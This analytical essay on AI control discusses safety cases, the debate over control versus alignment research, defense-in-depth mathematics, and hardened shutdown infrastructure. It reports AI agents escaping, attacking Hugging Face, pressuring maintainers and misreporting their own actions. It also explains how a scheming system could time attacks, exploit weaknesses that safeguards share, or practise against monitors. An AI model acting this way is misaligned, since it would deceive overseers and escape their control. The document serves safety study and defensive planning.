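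Developers have to make the handover before they build systems they can't contain, and they have to choose the right systems. Before the handover, a mistake about a system's aims is survivable because the safeguards don't rely on those aims. Afterwards, the systems have the access and authority that developers had been withholding. If they turn out to be scheming, people have given them much of what they would otherwise have had to seize. Control therefore postpones the need for trust, and the safety of the handover depends on how much the evidence of trustworthiness has improved by the time developers act on it.

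### What a developer would have to show

Engineers in other dangerous industries already present this kind of evidence in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

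The emphasis on training is new. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry's earlier safety frameworks focused on finished models and not enough on development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never reached a customer, so a framework that applied only from release would not have covered them.

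The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides OpenAI's guidelines into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop work if that rate passes a set limit. They should also attack their own containment to find gaps, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a monitoring system that can pause a run before it does harm.

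Under other provisions, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. Their performance reviews should cover the safety case and the response to any incident. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, for instance into training data or the grading of other models, so that they can undo its effects. Such tracing matters a great deal for a handover, because a misaligned AI researcher could otherwise go on influencing its successors long after its developer had switched it off.

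A safety case for OpenAI's July test would have stated, wrongly, that the agents worked alone and had no internet access. Writing this down might have led somebody to check, but staff who investigated an alarm in June still advised against stopping the run. A safety case protects people only if somebody keeps testing its assumptions while the system is running and can recognise when one has failed.

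OpenAI's guidelines also fall short of a pure control argument, which would have to hold even if every hopeful belief about the model's aims were wrong. The company treats alignment training as the first line of defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring during research. Alignment becomes more important when models gain broader access in deployment. This is practical, since a model without access to anything is of little use, but it means relying more on trust as the model gains opportunities to cause harm.

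Another gap is that the September guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes. They therefore don't cover a company's use of AI for alignment research, which is a form of internal deployment and which the control strategy depends on. However, OpenAI reports that it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

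OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unplanned complexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks that fully implementing them would put the company far ahead of present practice. Another weakness is that the reviewers with vetoes all work for the company whose run they are judging. Altman says he is open to independent auditors.

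### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth thinks control addresses a fairly small part of the danger. He considers 2% to 20% a reasonable estimate of the chance that early transformative AI successfully schemes against people. But he expects most of the risk to come from the superintelligence that follows, and from bad research on how to align it.

In his median story, no AI has to scheme. A company asks its AI systems to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and they produce what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers can't test the work properly without building a superintelligence, so they accept it and build one. In one variation, the AI system flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In another, they ask it to criticise its own proposal, and its answers are convincing but fatally flawed. Even if someone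 correctly establishes that the system isn't scheming, its research may still be wrong.

He thinks adding more generations between early AI and superintelligence doesn't help, because each generation must then get the next to do sound alignment work. If four such steps each have an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance that all four go well is only 66%.

Shlegeris replies that these limits are real but don't justify giving control less than, say, a fifth of safety research. Preventing early systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research seems robustly good to him. An escape could also make the later danger worse by pushing developers to build a superintelligence they couldn't control, when they would otherwise have held off. He counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control, though researchers have mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes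 because that problem is technically simpler.

A commenter on the essay illustrated the disagreement with numbers. Suppose early AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% risk. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9%. If a billion dollars of control research halves the first risk, the chance of survival rises to 0.95%. If the same money spent on alignment instead cuts the second risk to 98%, it rises to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both are worth billions, which may be true, but on these figures alignment research adds eighteen times as much to the chance of survival as control research does.

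Whether or not the 99% figure is right, if the early risk is 10%, even perfect control can raise the overall chance of survival by only about a ninth, as long as the later risk stays the same. To do much more, control has to lower the later risk by getting sound research out of AI systems. Shlegeris's extension of control to research quality is therefore more important to the strategy than stopping escapes, unless the early risk is far higher than Wentworth believes.

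Some readers hope developers could learn to trust AI research by first seeing it succeed on problems where people can check the answers, such as old puzzles in physics or biology. The response in the comments is that the same systems could make real breakthroughs there and still produce slop on alignment. Training rewards whatever evaluators approve of, so where they can't tell good work from bad, it rewards playing to their biases. This problem is serious for proposals about superintelligence but less so for research on present systems, because another team can repeat an experiment on an existing model.

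The planned handover relies on this difference. If the goal is an AI researcher that isn't superintelligent, people can test it, compare it with others and correct it before they depend on it. They still can't observe how it would behave once it had power, and its trustworthiness may be nearly as hard to verify as the research Wentworth worries about. Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had traced their disagreement to how likely early systems are to scheme and how hard scheming is to fix, and that neither had yet argued this out.

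### Knowing when the range ends

A developer relying on control has to know roughly what its systems can do, and recent experience suggests that developers often find out late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. This is a good way to handle recoverable failures, but it can begin only after a failure, and near the end of the range the first one might be too severe to recover from.

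Monitoring may be the first control measure to weaken. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The company wants developers to show that they can still monitor a model before they go beyond a first capability threshold. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for companies to agree in advance on the monitoring improvements that each threshold would require, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Requirements set in advance are harder to relax when a promising model is waiting. But tests on models that aren't hiding anything could overstate how well monitors would work on a model that was.

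Wentworth describes how monitoring could fail without any deception. Future systems might reason at such length that the record resembles an entire society's correspondence. No human could read it all, spot checks would miss the context, and summarising it accurately would itself be a hard research problem. What the systems write might also be a poor guide to their effects, as with a charity that constantly discusses poverty but does little to reduce it.

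AI systems could do the reading. In August 2026 OpenAI expected models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). AI monitors extend the range only if they are trustworthy and not too far behind the systems they watch. A new generation also isn't guaranteed to behave better than the last. OpenAI's tests caught one decline, in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release it cancelled. The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor and was less honest with users about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes.

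If the end of the range is hard to locate, the obvious precaution is to stop well before it. How large a margin developers can leave depends on how useful the systems near the end would be and on what competitors are doing.

### Pressure to go past the range

Control takes money and time. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, according to Help Net Security. The company also stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

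The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in April 2025 that, under its safety framework, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change didn't increase the overall level of risk. The condition is sensible but easy to satisfy on paper, because a company can always argue that its rival has already created most of the risk. By September 2026 Altman took a firmer line, saying that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that pacing development did not mean stopping it.

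A more basic problem is that AI labour can also speed up capabilities research. One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that people would use controlled AI systems to build superintelligence at least as eagerly as to align it. Suppose the safety research needed for a handover takes three years at human speed, but AI capabilities would exceed the controllable range in two. If AI makes both kinds of research four times faster, capabilities exceed that range after six months and the safety research takes nine, so it still comes too late. If developers instead hold capabilities steady, the same AI labour finishes the safety research in nine months, while the AI is still controllable.

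Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, but that it might still be right. He doesn't present control as a complete plan, and Redwood's essay says companies should be very wary of building wildly superintelligent systems. Another reader suggested that control might still help safety research more than capabilities research, because scheming systems would be more inclined to hold back on safety. Someone else doubted this, since a scheming system might also have reason to fear a superintelligence with different aims. Neither possibility is dependable enough to replace a decision to slow down.

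### A climb to Armageddon

Buying time might even do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that if AI is also certain to fail, safety measures that delay the failure could make it worse by giving AI time to become more powerful.

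1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The paper defines a failure as any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. It presents the argument as a puzzle, in which the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is hard to believe. It doesn't extend the argument to precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous over time. Control fits the third premise unusually well, because its purpose is to let developers use systems they would otherwise have to leave alone.

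Cappelen and his co-authors consider three kinds of response. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that destruction doesn't require the precision that near-perfect safety does. They add that even if AI strengthens safety and danger equally, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad fluctuation is enough for disaster. The control plan needs weaker optimism, since its safeguards have to hold only until the handover. Trustworthy successors could then lower the yearly risk fast enough that eventual failure would no longer be certain.

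Mitigators reject the second premise and propose severity bounding. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the people limiting the damage are as fallible as those preventing it, and that undoing harm is like trying to cancel a ripple in a pond after throwing in the rock. The comparison suits a released virus better than a contained AI system. People can cut off a system's access to stop it from causing more harm without reversing every effect it has already had.

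The paper also concedes that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, so they might be a great idea. Control resembles the handles more than the chalk, because the same restrictions that prevent a failure also limit what a failing system can reach. This holds only while the system is not capable enough to overcome those restrictions.

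Holists look beyond the first failure. They may argue that people learn from failures, that AI's benefits outweigh the risk, or that disaster is coming anyway and safety measures can at least save lives before it arrives. The paper's reply to the argument about learning is that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. But this doesn't follow if a climber gets up after a small fall and carries on to the same dangerous height.

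Suppose that without control, serious failures happen in years 2, 4 and 6, and that their chances of escalating are 1%, 10% and 40%, rising as AI becomes more capable. Control prevents the first two failures but not the third. Suppose also that the research people do with controlled AI may cut the third failure's chance of escalating to 10%.

| After the failure in year 2, developers who lack control | Chance of takeover without control | With control that only delays failure | With control and useful research |
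|---|---|---|---|
| stop for good | 1% | 40% | 10% |
| have an even chance of stopping for good | 24% | 40% | 10% |
| carry on | 47% | 40% | 10% |

In this example, which uses invented figures, control that only delays failure is harmful if the early failure has more than about a one in seven chance of making developers stop for good. If control also produces the research, that chance would have to exceed 80% for control to be harmful. So the argument applies to developers who use the time to build stronger systems, but is much weaker against those who use it to make systems trustworthy. The comparison also leaves out the people early failures would kill.

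Nobody knows how likely a serious early failure would be to stop development. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI paused work for weeks at most, but none of those incidents killed anyone, and a disaster with 10,000 deaths could provoke a much stronger reaction. One commenter on Wentworth's essay was conflicted about control, fearing that it would prevent the minor disasters that might alarm people in time. Developers could make up for some of that lost warning by publishing the attempts their safeguards stop, in enough detail for outsiders to judge how close each one came to succeeding. People would then have evidence of the danger before a disaster, though a thwarted attempt may well alarm them less than a successful one.

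## Defense in depth against an adversary that plans

Developers who rely on AI control expect some safeguards to fail, so they use *defense in depth*, which puts several safeguards in series so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Control measures are the inner layers, and hardened infrastructure and emergency shutdown are the outer ones. On this view, severity bounding only has to stop a misaligned system's attempts that get past the other safeguards.

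Nuclear power is the standard example of defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) describes multiple levels of protection that correct or compensate for failures of equipment, behaviour or organisation. The agency's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) considers five levels. Roughly, operators try to keep the plant running normally, catch departures from normal running, handle the accidents its designers planned for, limit the damage if the reactor core melts, and protect people nearby if radiation escapes. The last two levels bound the severity of an accident. Aviation also uses layers of protection. Airports try to keep taxiing aircraft off the runway in use, controllers clear each take-off, and crews keep a lookout.

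### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply the idea to threats to the whole species. They separate prevention, which stops a catastrophe from happening, from response, which stops it from becoming global, and from resilience, which lets some people survive and rebuild even if it does. The chance that a given threat causes extinction is

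p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a lasting recovery. If each is 10%, p is 0.1%.

In the three-state model, c corresponds to the failure rate f, and g × e corresponds to the escalation probability q. Severity bounding therefore covers two of the three layers, response and resilience. The match isn't exact, because people could survive a takeover. For a takeover, e would be the chance that people never regain power.

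As with f and q, halving any one factor halves the product, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor a given budget can halve the most times. A factor close to 100% is usually a bad choice. For example, once a large asteroid hits the Earth, a global catastrophe is almost certain, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food than on a response in between. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all three, because the cheap improvements to any one of them soon run out.

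One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its aims. The paper classes this as an *agency risk*, in which somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Submarine crews and isolated communities might survive a pandemic because a pandemic doesn't target them, but an agent can anticipate where people will hide and plan for it. Against a system beyond containment capacity, g and e might therefore both be close to 100%. The paper's advice would then be to spend the money on prevention, as critics of severity bounding recommend. Against weaker systems, the same advice supports spending on all three layers of defense.

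The paper doesn't model how the layers affect one another. Its formula allows for this in principle, because g and e are each the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier layers have already failed. So it is a mistake to fill in the formula with figures from tests of each layer alone.

### Layers that share a weakness

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers "and nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, a layer's worth is easy to calculate. Five layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 100,000 attempts, and a sixth would make that once in a million.

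Now suppose that 5% of attempts hit a weakness that every layer shares. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall because its other failures are rarer, so testing the layers one by one would show no difference.

| Number of layers | Chance that all fail if they are independent | Chance that all fail if 5% of attempts meet a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
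| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00004% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5% |

With the shared weakness, five layers are about 5,000 times more likely to fail than they seem, and nearly all the benefit of adding layers comes from the second. A sixth layer with the same weakness would add almost no protection, but one without that weakness would halve the danger to 2.5% even if it failed half the time. A poor safeguard can therefore add more protection than a good one if it fails for different reasons than the existing layers.

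When layers share a weakness, the failure of one also raises the probability that the next will fail. If the layers are independent, the next layer has a 10% chance of failing whether or not the earlier ones held. In the table's second case, the next layer fails 53% of the time once one has failed, and the third fails 95% of the time once two have failed. If an incident report then said that three of five layers had failed and the other two were intact, those two would be much less reassuring than independent layers.

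The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 shows how a single cause can defeat many safeguards. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's engineered systems did remarkably well even in conditions considerably beyond those they were designed for. But the plant relied on rules such as the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety function to keep working if any one component fails, and the tsunami disabled many components at once.

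Engineers can make safety layers partly independent by separating systems. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the ATLAS experiment has a dedicated safety system that can put equipment into a safe state without relying on the software that normally runs the detector. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes this arrangement and an accident that shows its limits. In 2008 an electrical fault in CERN's main accelerator released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate far above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. If several layers are designed around the same worst case, an error in that estimate affects all of them. CERN could revise its analysis and protections afterwards because the accident was recoverable.

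Independence is harder to get when the layers are made of software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers working separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 AI models, and also found substantial shared failure. Diversity helped, but the failures were still far from independent. Their study has not yet been peer reviewed, and it concerns ordinary bugs, not misaligned aims.

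The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If this continues, AI monitors will become less independent of the systems they watch around the time developers need them most.

### Why accidents and adversaries differ

An AI system that plans can act when defenses are weakest, whereas a pump can break whether or not the backup generator is working. Suppose all five of a company's layers of defense are weak for one hour a year, during a change of shift. An accident that could happen at any time has about a 1 in 8,760 chance, or 0.01%, of falling in that hour. A system that knows the schedule can wait for that hour, which raises the chance to nearly 100%.

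The 5% of attempts that met a shared weakness likewise did so by chance. If a misaligned system can search for the weakness before it acts, the chance that all the layers fail is roughly the chance that the system finds the weakness, which could be 60% if it is good at hacking. Records of past accidents can't be used to estimate this chance, because it depends on the attacker's ability.

Computer security researchers have long made the same distinction. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) discusses the protocols that computers use to identify one another. These consist of only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely find flaws in well-known protocols years after publication. They are hard to design because a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will, which is like programming a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment".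 Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this with programming "Murphy's computer", where the errors are only random. If a few messages are this hard to secure, there is little reason to expect the first design for a whole AI company to be free of shared weaknesses.

Bad luck can remove a safeguard. The deadliest accident in aviation history happened in 1977, when two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite this as an example of one event weakening the defences against another. The terrorists didn't intend the collision, but an adversary that understood the airport could have caused the congestion on purpose.

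An adversary can also exploit whatever the layers all depend on. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that a plant's physical barriers aren't independent, since they all detect or delay an intruder until somebody responds. If five barriers each delay an intruder by ten minutes, guards who take forty minutes to arrive can stop him, but guards who take an hour are too late, even if every barrier holds for the full ten minutes. An intruder who needs only two minutes per barrier gets through all five in ten minutes, before even the faster guards arrive. OpenAI's alarms in 2026 likewise all depended on the company's staff, who misjudged them.

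People sometimes resist an adversary, as the software maintainer in AISI's test did by refusing the code. But an agent that can pressure hundreds of maintainers needs only one to accept its code.

Extra guards can make security worse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned against simply adding security forces at American nuclear sites. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons: errors that affect several guards at once, guards who leave the work to each other, and overcompensation, which means taking more risks because security seems better. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three, though a simulation of a generic security system can't show how often extra guards make security worse at real sites.

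Insiders are especially relevant to AI because AI monitors with wide access could help an intruder past the other defenses. Suppose each guard misses an intruder 10% of the time and has a separate 1% chance of being an accomplice who can let him past all the others. With one guard, the intruder succeeds about 11% of the time. A second guard cuts this to 3.0%, but a third raises it to 3.1%, and ten guards make it nearly 10%. If the guards were copies of one AI model, either all or none would be accomplices, so adding copies would leave the chance of having an accomplice at 1%.

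### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far the methods for training AI systems to behave well share weaknesses. They compared seven techniques:

- *Human feedback* rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- *AI feedback* has another model do the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalization* uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
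- *Debate* has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

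They then considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail.

| Condition | Techniques that it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | All except debate and Scientist AI |
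| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification, possibly Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

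Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are the three techniques easiest to add to current training methods, and they share almost all their weaknesses. The only difference is that human feedback is not vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. A developer who uses all three therefore has fewer than three independent layers of defense. Dung and Mai describe an extreme case in which ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and always fail together. Combined, they fail ten times as often as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

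The most promising combination in the table is debate with representation engineering. Debate could expose a model that pretends to be aligned and might fool representation engineering, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over. Dung and Mai knew of no leading model whose developers had built debate into its training, so this pairing is still a research proposal.

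Dung and Mai describe their theoretical analysis as exploratory. They assess whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is or how often techniques would fail together, so their results can't provide a measured figure to replace the 5% in the earlier example. They also leave out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm from imperfectly aligned systems, though they consider these promising additions because such measures work so differently from the techniques they assessed.

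However, some of the conditions also affect those layers. A model that pretends to be aligned during training will probably also behave well in the tests that determine how much access it gets, and collusion could defeat AI monitors as well as AI feedback. Scheming could therefore plausibly undermine both the techniques meant to prevent it and some of the layers meant to contain it.

### What imperfect layers can still do

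Defenders of layering can accept all this and reply that layers don't have to be perfect. Each one is another safeguard for a misaligned system to understand, another chance for people to notice an attempt to get past the safeguards, and another reason for the system not to try.

Noticing an attack matters a great deal because the attacker may try more than once. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers could get past AI safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a safeguard that stopped about 93% of them would still fail this often.

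Layers multiply their protection only if the attacker has to get past all of them in a single attempt. With five independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts, the attacker needs 100,000 attempts on average. But if it can work on one layer at a time and keep its progress, it needs about ten attempts per layer, or fifty in all. The defense then depends on somebody noticing the failed attempts and ending the attack. The following table gives the chance that the attacker gets through all five layers before that happens.

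| Chance that each try at a layer succeeds | People notice 20% of failed tries | People notice 2% of failed tries | People notice none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 44% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 91% | 100% |

In the first case, each layer is weak and people miss four out of five failed attempts, yet the attacker almost always loses. The reply is most convincing here, and it doesn't require any layer to be perfect. The same five layers are nearly useless against a system that is better at both getting through and hiding. The calculation also assumes that people respond properly to the first failed attempt they notice, which OpenAI didn't do in June or July.

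Deterrence depends on the same numbers. A system might get a fifth of what it wants by cooperating, everything by taking over, and nothing if people caught it. It would then gain from attempting a takeover only if its chance of success were above 20%, so it would hold back in the first case, at 0.6%, but not in any of the others. This reason to hold back disappears if the system expects its developers to replace it even if it cooperates.

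Uncertainty can add to the deterrent. A system that can't tell which safeguards exist or whether an opportunity is a trap may overestimate the danger and pass up even a real opportunity. But uncertainty can also encourage an attack, as it did when Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. Developers who make tests hard to distinguish from reality should therefore also train models to behave as if their actions had real consequences.

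These benefits hold when the layers fail for different reasons, when failed attempts leave traces that somebody acts on, and when the system can't practise in private. They are most likely to hold for systems near or below human ability, which have to learn about the defences by testing them. A sufficiently able system might instead plan against all the layers together. It could practise on copies of the monitoring software until it found a way past, or take over an administrator's account that controls every layer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar with one stolen credential, though they weren't superhuman planners.

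Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it usually gets past layered defenses by exploiting a weakness the layers share. Developers can get some evidence by asking a hostile test team to find a single route through all the layers, since testing each layer alone would miss a shared weakness. If the team finds a route, the developers know what to separate, but if it doesn't, there may still be a shared weakness that was too hard for that team to find.

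## Hardened infrastructure and emergency shutdown

Some barriers work no matter how intelligent the attacker is. With a *one-time pad*, the sender shifts each letter of a message by a secret, random amount and never uses the same shifts again. An eavesdropper who intercepts five scrambled letters can't tell whether they mean "heart" or "train", because one set of shifts produces them from "heart" and another, equally likely set produces them from "train". Even a superintelligence couldn't work out the word from the scrambled letters, because they don't contain enough information to identify it.

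Layers of ordinary safeguards may share a flaw that only a better planner than their designers would find. People might be able to keep the equipment they need for recovery out of an AI system's reach, however capable the system became, by using barriers like the one-time pad, which no amount of computing power can break. Containment capacity would then have no upper limit, so severity bounding would work at every level of capability.

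### Limits on any intelligence

Geist and Moon's RAND working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025) proposes a preliminary framework for finding limits that would constrain any artificial general intelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* uses such limits as building blocks for security. The limits come from information theory (the basis of the one-time pad), the difficulty of certain computations, and the physical world (software can't turn a valve that has no motor).

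These limits differ in strength. A common type of encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. A billion machines, each trying a billion billion keys a second, would need more than 10^42 years to try them all. But the number of keys only stops an attacker who has to guess. Nobody has proved that everyday encryption, unlike the one-time pad, has no shortcut, and a system far better than people at mathematics might find one.

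Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange messages while an AI system called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to discovering new physics, Alice and Bob add defenses. They take their keys offline, put their equipment inside metal enclosures that block radio signals, adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. With each added defense, AIvan needs more time or computing power, and people have more chance to notice it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that such barriers could delay and expose even a superintelligent attacker for long enough to be useful, though they don't claim that a perfect defense is possible.

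A secret message is among the easiest things to protect because it only has to stay secret. A power grid has to respond to demand, accept repairs and take instructions from thousands of people, so nobody can isolate it completely. Even the one-time pad depends on human care, because the proof that it is unbreakable assumes that no key is reused. In the 1940s Soviet suppliers printed some pages of random key twice, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read part of the traffic.

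Defenders also face fundamental limits. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems about what cannot be done with AI, partly as a warning to safety researchers. A well-known result in computer science is that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever take a particular action. People therefore can't build a perfect checker for dangerous software, though they can verify programs simple enough to analyse.

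AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster can't predict a chaotic system far ahead, because tiny uncertainties grow until the forecast is useless. If the uncertainty doubles every day, measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days. A takeover plan that required an exact forecast of a chaotic process months ahead would probably fail. But a planner that can watch events and adjust needs much less foresight, just as a pilot can land in turbulence without predicting every gust.

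### Having to persuade several people

If the technical barriers hold, an attacker has to persuade people instead. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think this would still help the defenders, because persuasion is uncertain and a failed attempt may give the attacker away. They suggest rules that require several people to approve an action, or that divide a secret so that no single person can reveal it.

Yudkowsky tested the simplest case, a single human gatekeeper, by playing a superintelligence trying to talk its way out. He often won, which many people took as evidence that containment was hopeless, but some gatekeepers refused. If release instead required five people to agree independently, an AI system that could persuade any one of them 60% of the time would succeed about 8% of the time.

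How much such a rule helps depends on whether the attacking system needs people to approve an action, such as opening a vault, or to refuse one, such as shutting the system down. The table assumes five people, each with an independent 20% chance of being persuaded.

| Approvals needed | Attacker gets a dangerous action approved | Attacker blocks a shutdown that all five would otherwise approve |
|---|---|---|
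| Any one of five | 67% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring everyone's agreement makes the vault very secure, but it also lets any one person block a shutdown by refusing. A sensible rule would therefore let a few people switch equipment off but require many to switch it back on. An attacker could exploit this by tricking someone into cutting a city's power, so the rule suits equipment that people can safely do without for a while.

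The figures also depend on each person judging independently. One forged video might convince all five, so at least one of them should have another source of information, such as a gauge on the machine itself.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher builds on this work to plan for incidents in which an AI system is already outside human control. He wants to identify every scenario in which regaining control would be impossible, then change the world beforehand so that it would be possible, even if it would require extreme sacrifices. If people could make a superintelligence depend on things it couldn't get, they wouldn't have to outsmart it.

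In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, robots' hardware would stop them from working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. A system that seized a robot factory would then lose it when the permissions ran out. In another, power stations would keep a physical shutdown control that no hacker could bypass, and restarting them would require two people to authenticate in person. He admits that both examples need far more technical detail. The full list would need continual revision, and he isn't sure which organisation could manage the work.

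For incidents that people can still end, he sorts hostile systems by their capability and by how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure.

| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower capability** | *Nuisance rogue*: resists shutdown and may do harm, but people can contain it without much trouble | *Swarm*: many modest agents copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices, and are hard to remove together |
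| **Higher capability** | *Self-exfiltration window*: a capable system has just got free but still depends on computers that people can identify | *Rogue AI*: a capable system has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or machines |

The self-exfiltration window may be short. During that window, a system needs only time and access to become deeply entrenched, so an early response can be far more valuable than a stronger one a week later.

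He divides responses into three classes. Class 0 covers measures that disrupt no more than one data centre, such as closer monitoring or isolating a system. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres, cutting networks and disabling robots. In Class 2, governments shut down critical infrastructure such as power, and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse. Against a hostile system, people would move up the classes as necessary and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The idea comes from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, though here the steps mainly keep the response proportionate and determine who has to authorise it.

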